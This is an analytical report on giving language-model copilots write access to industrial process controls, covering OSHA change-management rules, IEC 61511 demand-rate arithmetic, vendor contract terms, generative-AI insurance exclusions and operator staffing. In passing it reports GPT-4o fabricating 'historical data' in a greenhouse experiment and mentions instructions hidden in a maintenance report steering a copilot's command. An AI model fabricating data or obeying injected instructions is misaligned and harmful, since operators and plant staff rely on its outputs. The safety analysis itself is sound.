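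OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, enforces a broader duty to manage changes. Its process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to processes that hold at least a threshold quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. The threshold for chlorine is 1,500 pounds, so a single one-ton container is enough to bring a process under the rule, according to the OSHA enforcement directive reproduced in the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *AKOSH Program Directive No. 24-04* (2024).

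The rule requires written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. The exception is again replacement in kind, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule, and J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) reproduces its list of what a plant must settle before any change:

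- the technical basis
- the effect on safety and health
- any new operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

Going through this for every setpoint change would be impractical. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* uses the limits in the operating procedures as the boundary. Operators need the flexibility to keep the plant safe within those limits, but going outside them requires review and approval. If the tank's procedures allow 65 to 75 °C, raising the setpoint from 70 to 71 °C is ordinary operation, but raising it to 77 °C is a change that needs review and approval.

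However, the same appendix also lists "changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality" as a change in process technology. A copilot that trims setpoints to save steam or raise output does something similar. This probably means that the plant needs a review when it adopts a new operating range, and not each time the temperature moves within the range. But the appendix refers to the operator's flexibility, which presumably means that of a trained person. OSHA requires plants to train operators in the procedures and to confirm that they understood the training. A copilot hasn't had this training, so it is doubtful that a plant can give it the operator's flexibility without a review.

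Under AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Replacement in Kind* (2020), an insurer's guide to preventing property losses, raising the process temperature within specified limits needs no change review, but activating or deactivating advanced process control does. The guide isn't law, but a plant that treated a copilot the same way would review its write access once, before switching it on, and then let it move setpoints within the approved range. A plant that wanted the copilot on at night and off during the day would do well to approve both arrangements at the start, because otherwise each switch would need its own review. A trial would need review too, because OSHA's guidelines apply management of change to temporary changes and recommend a time limit for them.

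The review might be difficult to pass. Under OSHA's guidelines, the operating instructions for a computerised control system need to describe the software's logic. Engineers can describe a guard layer's logic in a page or two, but they can't do this for a language model. The review is therefore much easier if the safety case depends on the guard layer and would hold even if the model's output were bad.

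OSHA also counts computer program revisions as changes, so if a vendor replaces the model behind a copilot that runs on its servers, the plant may have made a change that nobody there reviewed. For changes with minor, well-understood effects, OSHA accepts a checklist that an authorised person goes through. That could be enough for a new model behind an unchanged guard layer, but hardly for one connected directly to the controls.

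Practice is looser than the guidance. Marszal says that plants generally don't need management of change to alter an ordinary control loop, such as when switching it to manual. But OSHA's directive treats the basic process control system as covered equipment for inspection and maintenance. OSHA's *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion in the Scope*, a training handout, includes controls, interlocks, computerised systems and process limits. The table applies these sources to the kinds of write a copilot might make, with setpoints split into two categories.

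| Write | Does IEC 61511's modification duty apply? | Does OSHA's guidance call for a change review? |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint inside approved limits | No | No, once the plant has approved the copilot's access |
| Setpoint outside approved limits | No, but the hazard analysis may no longer hold | Yes |
| Controller tuning | Usually not | Probably, though many plants may not do one |
| Alarm settings | Yes, if the alarm is part of a safety instrumented system | Yes |
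| Control logic | Only if a safety function depends on it | Yes |
| Safety functions | Yes | Yes |

### The limits have to be right

The first row works only if someone has written down sensible limits. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, by two safety consultants, explains that a plant covered by OSHA's rule needs both operating limits, which mark the range for normal running, and safe limits, beyond which operation becomes unsafe. For the tank, the operating limits are 65 and 75 °C, and the upper safe limit might be 95 °C. A guard layer should enforce the operating limits, because a copilot allowed to operate anywhere below the safe limit could set off the trip.

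The consultants' audits often find only one set of limits, with no indication of which kind it is. Some plants just cite the alarm settings in the control system, although engineers chose many of those for product quality, not safety. Other plants have no limits for important variables such as reactor temperature. A large process can need hundreds of limits, and plants that have been through seven to nine audits since the rule began in 1992 still have these problems.

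This practical objection to write access has nothing to do with language models. If a plant copied its alarm settings into a guard layer, the guard layer would enforce limits that nobody had chosen for that purpose. An operator with twenty years' experience may know that the written limit is wrong and stay away from it, but the copilot won't have that information unless someone has written it down.

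Even when the limits on each variable are correct, some combinations of values within those limits can be unsafe, as the drained vessel in Alhazmi's simulation showed. So the fact that a setpoint move needs no change review is weak evidence that it is harmless.

### How hourly writes could affect the accident rate

According to Marszal's quotation of Clause 8.2.2, the average frequency of dangerous failures of the basic process control system that start an accident sequence "shall not be assumed to be less than" 10⁻⁵ per hour. HSE uses the same minimum, which equals 0.0876 dangerous failures a year. Most companies round this up to 0.1. A company that wants to claim a lower rate has to design and run the control loop as a safety system, under all the standard's requirements.

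According to Marszal, people complain about this number in nearly every risk meeting. It implies that a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year, far more than plants see. He agrees that the number is pessimistic but defends it, partly because people can change ordinary control loops so freely and the number has to account for human errors that a hardware calculation would miss. That defence is relevant to copilots because they would be one more source of loosely controlled changes.

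The following example is illustrative, and the copilot's error rate is invented. Suppose that a copilot writes a setpoint every hour, and that one write in 10,000 is dangerous, meaning that it would drive the process to the trip if nothing else stopped it. Each such event is a demand on the safety system. The copilot then adds:

8,760 writes a year × 1/10,000 = 0.876 demands a year

That is ten times the minimum for ordinary control. Suppose also that the safety function fails on one demand in 100. The accident frequency is the number of demands multiplied by that probability:

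- before: 0.0876 × 0.01 = 0.00088 accidents a year, or one in about 1,140 years
- after: (0.0876 + 0.876) × 0.01 = 0.0096 accidents a year, or one in about 104 years

Even a copilot error rate of 0.01% makes the accident eleven times as likely. If Marszal is right that real control loops fail less often than the minimum rate used in this comparison, the true increase is larger.

The next table adds some possible checks on the copilot's commands. The fractions are also invented, though the nine in ten is loosely based on HSE's usual assumption about operators.

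| Arrangement | Demands a year | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control only | 0.088 | 1,140 years |
| Copilot with no check | 0.96 | 104 years |
| Operator stops half of the dangerous writes | 0.53 | 190 years |
| Operator stops nine in ten | 0.18 | 570 years |
| Guard layer stops 99 in 100 | 0.096 | 1,040 years |

How often the model writes setpoints matters as much as its error rate. At the same error rate, one write a day would add only 0.037 demands a year, less than half of what the plant already assumes for ordinary control, while one every ten minutes would add more than five. A minimum time between changes, which Joo and Kim's guard layer enforces, therefore improves safety even if the model is no better at choosing each setpoint.

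The standard doesn't forbid the unchecked copilot. Clause 8.2.2 only prohibits a plant from assuming too low a demand rate, and a plant that expects more demands can compensate with better protection. To get back to roughly the original accident frequency, it would need a safety function that fails on one demand in 1,000 instead of one in 100. That usually requires extra sensors and valves, more frequent testing, or both, which is expensive compared with the steam the copilot saves. The unchecked copilot also brings the total close to one demand a year. Above that rate, the standard no longer treats the safety function as a low-demand one, and multiplying the demand rate by a failure probability is no longer the right way to calculate the accident frequency.

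The example overstates the risk by leaving out the alarm, which would give the operator a chance to step in before the trip. But it also assumes that a bad write has no effect on the trip itself, which could understate the risk. If the copilot could change the trip setting, the same mistake could create the demand and disable the protection, and the one-in-100 figure would no longer apply. The error rate is probably far too high for a well-limited process like the heated tank, because a target of 75 °C can't by itself take the liquid to 90 °C.

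### What if operators just press accept?

Limiting a copilot to advice is a weak safeguard if operators approve everything it recommends. After a few hundred good recommendations, an operator on a night shift may stop checking new ones. CISA and its partners warn about such reliance, but vendors don't appear to have published how often operators reject a copilot's advice, so there is little direct evidence from control rooms.

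Indirect evidence makes the worry plausible. HSE assumes that operators fail one time in ten when responding to an alarm. An alarm at least signals that something is wrong, whereas a bad recommendation may look just like a good one. A busy reader could easily have believed the "historical data" that GPT-4o made up in the greenhouse experiment. The audit findings also support the worry, because an operator can't check a recommendation against a table of limits that doesn't exist.

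Even if the objection is right about the button, it doesn't fully apply to the sign-off in IEC 61511. A change to a safety function has to be specified in writing, verified and approved, usually by more than one person and with time to think. These checks can also become routine, and the audits suggest that plants can operate for decades with poor paperwork. But a mistake has to get past several checks, and the work leaves records that an assessor can examine later.

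In the table, an operator who stops only half of the dangerous setpoint writes still nearly halves the accident frequency. Even careless approval helps, because it slows the copilot down. Nobody wants to approve a setpoint change every hour, and if she accepts three a day without reading them, the copilot adds about 0.11 demands a year instead of 0.88. A plant could get the same benefit by limiting a closed loop to three writes a day.

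The objection undermines the idea that a human in the loop is enough. It gives no reason to remove the operator and put nothing in her place, because the copilot's errors would be no rarer. A better response is to check the command itself, whoever sends it. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a forum post and so not much of an authority, sensibly advises designing the control system to prevent or verify operator commands that might place a demand on the protective system. If the tank's controls refuse 85 °C from anyone, the operator can't do much damage by accepting bad advice. An advisory-only plant needs that check almost as much as a closed-loop plant does.

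### Standards for AI and functional safety

IEC 61511 takes its principles from a time when engineers could read the logic they were approving, and standards bodies have started to add guidance for AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), published in January 2024, is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but doesn't set requirements that a plant could comply with. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI used to design safety functions.

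A copilot that writes setpoints below a conventional trip fits the second description. The report's scope includes such an arrangement as something to engineer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that functional safety rules out AI control. Most of the engineering is also familiar, because IEC 61511 already explains how to build the trip. It is still unclear how many demands the AI will place on the trip.

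A successor that will contain requirements, TS 22440, is being developed in three parts. According to the German standards body's page for the first part, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, that part will contain the requirements, and engineers should use it together with existing functional safety standards. It would therefore add to IEC 61511, not replace it. The second part, which BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes, is guidance. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples. The comment period for a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026, but the draft can still change considerably.

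Until the requirements are final, engineers have no agreed AI requirements for assessing a language model inside a safety function, which is a strong practical reason not to put one there. The planned first part also goes slightly further than TR 5469 on AI as a tool, because it covers using AI to verify safety functions as well as to design them. Verification is one of the checks behind the sign-off, so the final text could affect how much of that work a copilot may do. An engineer who relies on the copilot's results would still have to be competent to judge them.

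## Who pays if an AI-written command does damage, and will insurers cover it?

The plant would usually pay, at least for its own losses. Automation vendors' standard terms make customers responsible for checking what the AI produces, and some limit the vendor's liability to a year's fees. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had standard wording they can add to liability policies to exclude harm arising out of generative AI.

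Both are good reasons for a plant to be careful with a copilot, but weaker reasons to keep it advisory-only, because nearly all of these terms apply to bad advice as well as bad commands.

### What the customer agrees to check

Rockwell Automation's *Software and Cloud Services Agreement* (2026), which covers the company's software generally, comes close to addressing write access. It defines "AI Output" to include an "action" as well as text and code, so a setpoint command would count. The customer is solely responsible for checking that the output is accurate and complete before relying on it. Rockwell supplies the output "as-is" and disclaims all liability for it as far as the law allows.

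Rockwell's customers also agree that AI output is never a substitute for work that a trained and qualified person should do. This may be the strongest contractual objection to a closed loop, but whether it applies depends on which work a person "should" do. Changing a trip setting is certainly such work. Moving the heated tank from 70 to 71 °C is harder to classify, because advanced process control makes such moves without anyone approving each one.

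Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use*, dated September 2025, similarly made customers solely responsible for checking output. Siemens gave no warranty and accepted no liability for inaccuracies. It did not intend the services for high-risk uses under the EU AI Act, but the terms did not expressly ban such uses and only required customers to notify Siemens if they planned one.

Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2026), the August 2026 version, is much shorter. Siemens removed the high-risk clause and the separate disclaimers, but kept the customer's duty to review output for accuracy, completeness and suitability before relying on it. Both versions apply to any service that Siemens identifies as using AI, not just those used in control rooms. Siemens' British website still showed the older version in November 2026, so customers should check which version their order refers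 to.

Removing the disclaimers probably changed little, because the AI terms only supplement a base agreement, Siemens' *Universal Customer Agreement* (2024). In the March 2024 edition, Siemens doesn't warrant that its products are error-free or fail-safe, and the customer has to judge whether they suit the intended use. Siemens does promise that cloud services will work substantially as their documentation describes. The 2025 AI terms withdrew that kind of promise for AI, and the 2026 terms may have restored it. But Siemens' remedy for a breach is to fix the service or refund prepaid fees, and neither would cover a damaged pump. Siemens has since issued a newer edition of the agreement, so some details may differ.

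AVEVA's *Industrial AI Assistant Service Description* (2026) applies to an assistant that answers questions about plant data and can generate charts and designs. AVEVA supplies it "with all faults" and doesn't guarantee the output will be safe. Customers are responsible for any action they take based on that output. AVEVA agrees to defend customers against some claims that the output infringes a copyright or patent, but makes no similar promise about physical damage.

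AVEVA's customers must also follow Microsoft's code of conduct for the Azure OpenAI service. A plant that wants to connect a copilot to its controls may therefore have to follow the model supplier's rules as well as the automation vendor's.

### How much could the plant recover?

These figures are invented. Suppose a plant pays $50,000 a year for a copilot on Rockwell's terms, and a bad setpoint overheats a tank. The plant loses $40,000 of product, $160,000 of equipment and $600,000 of production, or $800,000 in total.

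Rockwell's terms exclude lost profits and business interruption, so the plant could not recover most or all of the $600,000. The disclaimer for AI output should rule out recovering the rest. If a court refused to enforce the disclaimer, Rockwell's total liability would still be capped at the previous twelve months' fees, so the plant would recover at most $50,000 and bear the other $750,000, or 94% of the loss. Siemens' base agreement has a similar cap for subscriptions and also excludes loss of production.

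Under these terms, the result is the same whether the copilot wrote the setpoint or an operator entered it on the copilot's advice. Keeping the product advisory-only therefore doesn't save the vendor much on claims from its own customers.

A large customer might negotiate better terms, since Rockwell generally lets an individually agreed order form override its standard agreement. But another clause in the standard agreement says the liability limits apply despite any contrary provision in that or any other agreement, so the customer's lawyers would need to change that clause too.

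### Does a guard layer count as checking?

A duty to check output before relying on it suits a copilot that only advises. If a plant let the copilot run in a closed loop overnight, the plant would have accepted responsibility for a check that nobody carries out.

The clauses make the customer responsible for checking the output and mainly decide who bears the loss if it is wrong. They do not in themselves prohibit a closed loop, and a plant could knowingly accept that loss, as it does with many other risks.

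The plant could also argue that its guard layer does the checking. That is a good safety argument, but it doesn't fit Rockwell's wording very well, because a guard layer can confirm that 68 lies between 65 and 75 but not that 68 is the accurate answer. Siemens' wording is more helpful to the plant because it includes suitability. If engineers have established beforehand that every value in the band is acceptable, they can fairly claim to have reviewed the suitability of any command within it. It is uncertain whether a court would agree.

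When an operator has to confirm a change, she can check the command first. If she confirms it without reading it, the review does nothing for the plant's safety, but the review clause still protects the vendor because checking was the customer's job.

Other clauses restrict connections more directly. Rockwell's customers need its written permission to use the automation interfaces in its software with other companies' software. A plant that connected its own copilot through one of these interfaces without that permission could breach the agreement, even if the copilot only read data. Siemens' August terms bar customers from using its AI services to operate or configure AI that Siemens didn't provide, so a customer might not be allowed to have a Siemens copilot direct another company's agent. These rules may protect the vendors' business more than the plant, and they don't stop a vendor from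 giving its own copilot write access.

Rockwell also holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their user accounts. If a copilot logged in with an operator's account, the records might show that she made a change she had never seen. This is another reason to log the AI's actions under its own identity, as CISA and its partners advise.

### The high-risk clauses aren't specific to AI

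Rockwell doesn't intend its software for hazardous environments that need fail-safe performance, where a software failure could lead to death, injury or severe damage. Customers need Rockwell's written consent to use it there, and those who do so without consent have to cover Rockwell's losses and legal costs from any resulting claims.

This clause covers all software under the agreement, including products with no AI, though a plant that reads only the clause may conclude that a copilot has no place in a refinery. Law Insider, an online library of contract clauses, reproduces a similar ban from AVEVA's general software terms. AVEVA exempts engineering and configuration tools, among others, if their failure wouldn't cause that kind of harm. Siemens has a comparable clause in its terms for some cloud products, again with no mention of AI. Such clauses are weak evidence that vendors consider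 language models too dangerous to control equipment, because the same vendors apply these clauses to ordinary software.

Siemens' version includes a more useful test: whether a high-risk system depends on the Siemens product working properly. In another set of its cloud terms, Siemens defines a high-risk system as one that needs features such as fail-safe operation and whose failure could lead directly to death, injury or catastrophic property damage.

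If the heated tank has an independent trip and keeps its last setpoint when the copilot stops responding, the plant can argue that the tank doesn't depend on the copilot. That argument fails if the copilot can change the trip, and it is weak if the copilot must lower the setpoint in time to prevent an accident. The clause therefore leaves more room for bounded setpoint changes than for changes to safety functions.

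### What AVEVA demands when it is the buyer

AVEVA also buys AI from other companies. Its *Standard AI Terms* (2026) for these suppliers are far more demanding than the terms it offers its own customers.

| Issue | When AVEVA sells its assistant | When AVEVA buys AI |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | No guarantee that output is accurate or reliable | The supplier warrants the agreed performance and monitors accuracy |
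| Damage | The customer is responsible for actions based on output | The supplier is liable for damage that its breach of the terms causes |
| Security | No guarantee that the assistant is secure | The supplier warrants safeguards against attacks, including prompt injection where relevant |
| Faults | No warranty or technical support under the assistant's terms | The supplier reports on a breach of the terms within 24 hours and normally corrects it within 15 days |

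Suppliers also have to keep logs for at least six months and let AVEVA audit them. AVEVA can end the contract if the supplier wants to change a third-party model. AVEVA must expressly agree before a supplier can provide AI that counts as high-risk under the AI Act or similar laws. A plant that gave a copilot write access would want most of these protections itself, especially the logs and some control over when the model changes.

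The contrast has limits. The supplier owes AVEVA damages only if it has breached its obligations, so an error by a model that met every agreed benchmark might not count as a breach. Physical damage also isn't on AVEVA's list of breaches for which a supplier's liability is uncapped, so a cap in the main contract could still apply. And these are standard terms, which a supplier as large as Microsoft may refuse.

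Even so, AVEVA forbids its suppliers to exclude AI from the liability rules that apply to the rest of their software. It evidently considers this reasonable to ask of a software company. Its customers could ask AVEVA for the same terms, and its answer would show how confident it is in the assistant.

### Injured people haven't signed the contract

If the overheated tank scalds a contractor, the liability cap in the vendor's agreement with the plant doesn't bind him. Under Siemens' base agreement, the limits also don't apply where the law forbids them. A vendor can therefore be liable for much more in injury claims than in claims from the plant.

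In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes this exposure harder to avoid. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. However, the directive compensates only people, and it doesn't cover damage to property used only for business. The contractor could claim for his injuries if a defect in the copilot caused them, but the plant couldn't use the directive to recover its $800,000.

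The vendor may try to pass the cost of such a claim back to the plant. Siemens' base agreement requires customers to indemnify the company against claims relating to "Customer Content", which includes output that users generate from their own data with its cloud services. A setpoint command based on the plant's readings could well qualify. Siemens might then have to compensate the contractor and ask the plant for reimbursement. The indemnity protects the vendor only up to the amount the plant can pay, so the vendor still has a reason to worry about serious accidents.

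The best liability argument for keeping copilots advisory is that the operator makes the final decision. If an operator considered the copilot's advice and then raised the temperature, the vendor can argue that the operator's decision caused the accident. That defence is much weaker in a closed loop, where nobody made a separate decision. Vendors still face some risk from giving advice, because an injured contractor could argue that a dangerous recommendation was itself a defect. Since the argument concerns injuries, vendors have good reason to refuse to let a copilot write commands that could hurt someone, but much less reason to refuse when a setpoint change can at worst waste steam or spoil a batch.

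### What the generative AI exclusions remove

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported in October that the office was filing new forms in multiple states, including exclusions for generative AI, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026. Each insurer can decide whether to use the exclusions.

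Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of three forms.

| Form | Insurance it changes | Harm it excludes when it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
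| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

General liability insurance pays when other people make claims against the policyholder, so CG 40 47 matters most to a plant. If the plant's insurer had added it, the plant could have no cover for the scalded contractor's claim. CG 35 08 matters more to a company that sells a copilot or installs one for a customer. CG 40 48, also from the Insurance Services Office, doesn't exclude injuries or damaged equipment, so a plant whose insurer uses only that form has lost little cover.

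CG 35 08, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", with text and code among the examples. A copilot's recommendations and commands would both count as responses.

Because the definition includes code, the exclusion could also affect engineering copilots. Suppose a copilot writes a control program, an engineer reviews and loads it, and three years later a fault in the program injures someone. An insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, even though the copilot never had access to the controls.

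Conventional advanced process control would probably stay covered, because its mathematical model doesn't generate content in the ordinary sense. Optimisers that learn from plant data are harder to classify. An insurer might call the setpoints they produce a "response", and the definition doesn't clearly rule that out.

### Does human approval restore the cover?

Insurers probably can't be relied on to cover damage from an AI-written command. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurance broker's alert about the CG 40 47 exclusion, warns that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one of several causes of a loss. On that reading, an accident can still be excluded when an operator followed the copilot's bad advice, because the advice contributed to it.

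The plant would still have a better argument for coverage if the copilot only advised an operator than if it changed the controls itself. The plant could say that the injury arose out of the operator's decision, particularly if she had checked the recommendation against other readings. But Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, says no leading case has yet shown how courts will interpret the exclusions, so a plant would be unwise to choose an advisory copilot mainly because it expects to stay insured.

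W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, offers an even broader exclusion. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", quotes part of it. The exclusion removes cover for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". This wording applies to conventional machine learning as well as language models, and it clearly includes using a copilot for advice.

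However, Berkley designed the exclusion for different policies. According to Insurance Journal, these cover claims against directors and officers, professional errors, and breaches of fiduciary duty. The exclusion could therefore affect an engineering firm that a client sues over a copilot's mistake, or directors whose shareholders sue them after an accident. It also applies to a company's own rules and procedures on AI, so well-written rules for a copilot wouldn't avoid it.

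### Insurers are reacting to other kinds of AI claim

Plant accidents don't seem to be the reason for these exclusions. Insurance Journal cites a Gallagher study in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%. Another 10.2% were "personal injury" claims, but the study used that term for harms such as privacy violations and misuse of personal data, not physical injuries.

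McMullin likewise says most AI litigation so far has been about intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. So the exclusions show that insurers are nervous about generative AI in general, but give very little evidence of how dangerous insurers think it is for a copilot to change a setpoint.

Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusion forms at Verisk, says that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure a risk at all. A plant might thus keep insurance for its ordinary accidents by accepting an exclusion for those involving a copilot. That's a reasonable trade if the copilot does little, but a worse one if it writes setpoints every hour.

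### How many policies contain the exclusions?

Nobody seems to know yet how widely insurers are using the forms. McMullin has seen more insurers file with state regulators to use them, and she expects insurers to quickly add some kind of AI exclusion to most types of policy. But a filing only allows an insurer to use the wording, and does not show that the insurer has added it to any customer's policy. Lam told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms, and that new endorsements always attract interest.

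*Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, from an Australian insurance news service, reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to implementing them. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use Verisk's exclusions immediately. His company sells cover for the losses they exclude, so it would benefit if he were right.

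A traditional liability policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover harm involving AI, because nothing in it excludes that harm. McMullin calls this silent coverage. According to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could similarly cover data breaches involving AI, and policies for technology companies' errors could cover software failures. Fenwick also reports that insurers are adding explicit wording about AI, more often to exclude coverage than to promise it.

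A plant with silent coverage today could lose it at the next renewal, even if its copilot stays the same. McMullin notes that buyers have some influence, because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive when most businesses use AI. Some insurers may therefore keep covering the risk but charge more for it.

### The plant's own losses come under other policies

The Insurance Services Office's forms change liability insurance, which pays for harm to others. In the overheated tank example, the whole $800,000 was the plant's own loss, so the plant would have to claim for it under its property, machinery or business interruption insurance, which these forms don't change.

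Whether such a claim succeeds depends on the wording of the plant's policies. A bad setpoint might ruin a batch without causing a fire, an explosion or a broken machine, and the insurer may or may not count that as damage. A cyber exclusion might also apply if instructions hidden in a maintenance report caused the bad command. The risk manager should get answers to both questions, preferably in writing, before anyone gives the copilot write access.

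Most of these questions also apply to an advisory copilot. But an operator's mistake after bad advice looks like an ordinary operating error. Insurers have long experience with such errors but are less familiar with commands that no person chose.

### What AI cover can a plant buy?

Some insurers sell policies for the risks that others exclude. According to Big "I", Testudo planned to launch a policy at the end of 2025 that would cover injuries and property damage resulting from "reliance on, or interaction with" AI outputs. Munich Re and Armilla have introduced cover for generative AI.

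Testudo's wording suits advice better than automatic control, because an operator who follows a recommendation has clearly relied on it. In a closed loop, the plant has arguably relied on every command the copilot sends, but a buyer would be wise to have the insurer confirm that. Testudo's examples of likely customers are companies with customer service chatbots or AI that automates internal tasks, which suggests that chemical plants weren't its main target.

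The policy also excludes companies that develop generative AI or sell it as a service, and developers that adapt a general model for a specific system. An automation vendor would therefore need a different policy. A plant that built its own copilot, as Joo and Kim's research group did, should ask Testudo whether it would count as a developer too.

Testudo promises customers that it won't run invasive, time-consuming audits. This is convenient, but it suggests the insurer may not look closely at whether a plant has a guard layer or how well it works. Without a reliable error rate for copilots that write setpoints, a cautious insurer might charge a high premium, set a low payout limit, or do both.

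### Do insurers require copilots to stay advisory?

The Verisk forms exclude harm that arises out of generative AI, and CG 35 08 makes no exception for output that a person approved. If insurers had wanted to reward advisory-only use, they could have excluded only harm from AI acting without approval.

The closest thing to an insurer's position on automatic writes is a 2020 guide in which AXA XL advises plants to review advanced process control before activating it, but doesn't advise against using it. The guide predates today's copilots, and its advice is not a condition of cover.

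An underwriter can still ask how a plant uses AI and add conditions to its policy, and outsiders would rarely see those conditions. A vendor who says "the insurers won't allow it" may be right about a particular policy, but the customer should ask which insurer and which clause. If the vendor can't say, the claim is unsupported, and the plant's own broker would be a better person to ask.

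## Would write access relieve staff shortages or speed up response?

Write access would help mostly with unusual faults that occur when nobody is free to deal with them. Its supporters worry more about going without it than about the harm a copilot could do, because experienced operators are retiring and those who remain have only minutes to deal with a fault. Both problems are real, but advice can replace some of the lost knowledge, and conventional automation already handles the fastest responses.

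### How short of people are plants?

Some of the best staffing figures are for American water and wastewater treatment, which had 132,400 operators in 2024 and will have about 7% fewer by 2034, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators*. Utilities will still have about 10,700 openings a year, equal to about 8% of the workforce, all to replace people who retire or leave for other work. New operators need long on-the-job training and usually a state licence, so utilities can't replace people quickly.

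The American Water Works Association's 2026 report found that 21% of employees could retire within five years and that vacancy rates averaged 9%, according to Water News Network's *We Need To Attract, Develop and Sustain Skilled Water Professionals* (2026). These figures are rough because the report relies on a voluntary survey of 2,171 water professionals, a third of whom don't work for utilities, according to a law firm's summary, Mitchell Williams' *2026 State of the Water Industry* (2026). The problem is serious but not obviously getting worse, since the ageing workforce fell from third place among the industry's concerns in 2023 to ninth in the latest survey, according to Smart Cities Dive.

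Pay explains some of the shortage. Water operators earned a median of $58,260 in May 2024, compared with $70,740 for plant and system operators generally. Wastewater Digest's *NAWC and Bluefield Research highlight workforce challenges and solutions* (2026) summarises interviews with 30 utilities and other organisations, which cited limits on pay and competition from other industries as well as age. The utilities have responded with internships, clearer career paths and "second chance" hiring. A copilot might help utilities cope with vacancies, but it won't raise operators' pay.

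The evidence is thinner for refineries, chemical plants and control engineers. Much of it comes from companies that sell products meant to address staff shortages. For example, in a launch announcement in NCN Magazine, Honeywell's Jim Masso mentioned "the massive knowledge transfer of a retiring workforce" but gave no numbers.

### Lost knowledge and empty chairs

Suppose the heated tank's most experienced operator retires. The plant loses her knowledge, such as how the steam valve behaves in cold weather, and someone to staff the control room overnight. An advisory-only copilot can help with the lost knowledge, but it can't cover her shifts.

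TotalEnergies has tried the first kind of help at its Port Arthur refinery. *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (Control Global, 2026) describes Honeywell software that shows operators what happened when an alarm sounded in the past and which response worked best. It covers more than 300 points in the coker, a unit that uses heat to break heavy oil into lighter products, and the refinery's experts checked and approved the guidance. Thomas Klein, who works on process control there, said the software was valuable for new operators, whereas experienced ones can often see an alarm coming. None of this needs write access, but the software can only pass on knowledge that someone has recorded.

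A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays, sickness and training. If one of the five leaves, the other four have to work 42 hours a week each, even with no absences. Write access would relieve them only if the plant could then leave the post empty on some shifts.

### Could a plant run with fewer operators?

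HSE commissioned a method for checking staffing levels after it noticed chemical sites cutting their operating teams. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) explains the concern that such cuts could weaken a site's control of abnormal and emergency conditions. The method doesn't set a minimum number of operators. The Energy Institute's user guide to it, *Safe staffing arrangements*, treats hazardous incidents as the worst case for staffing because they often bring stress and a high workload and need a quick, effective response. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, takes a similar view in *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation*, which says a site needs enough qualified and experienced people to stay in control "under all foreseeable circumstances".

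A copilot with write access can reduce staff where routine work determines the size of the team, but not where emergencies do, because the copilot could foreseeably fail during an emergency. Suppose a site has two operators on each shift and needs both to handle a loss of steam. It still needs both if a copilot makes routine setpoint changes. But if the site employs the second operator only because routine work keeps the first one busy, the copilot might replace the second operator.

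The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that water plants may need fewer workers as they automate, but will still need skilled people for increasingly complex systems. It adds that operators must be able to run the equipment by hand after a power failure. A small plant may already have only one operator, so cutting that job would leave it unattended.

Removing the last operator can also invalidate the plant's safety calculations, which may count her response to an alarm as a layer of protection. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide from the consultancy The Petro Solutions, warns that counting her response may not be valid if the site isn't continuously staffed or if she is busy with another task, such as unloading a tanker. If the plant assumed that she fails one time in ten, losing that layer makes the accident she was meant to prevent ten times as likely,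 unless something replaces it.

A copilot that writes setpoints would be a poor replacement for an operator. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, explain that a plant can't count on an operator to correct her own mistake. The cause, such as fatigue or a gap in her knowledge, may still be there when the alarm sounds. Likewise, a model that misreads a tank once could easily misread it again for the same reason.

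Under this rule, if an operator accepts bad advice from an advisory-only copilot and enters 85 °C herself, the plant can't count on her to correct the mistake, because it is partly hers. She may be a better safeguard if the copilot writes 85 °C in a closed loop, since she had no part in the mistake. But she loses that advantage if she relies on the same copilot to explain the alarm.

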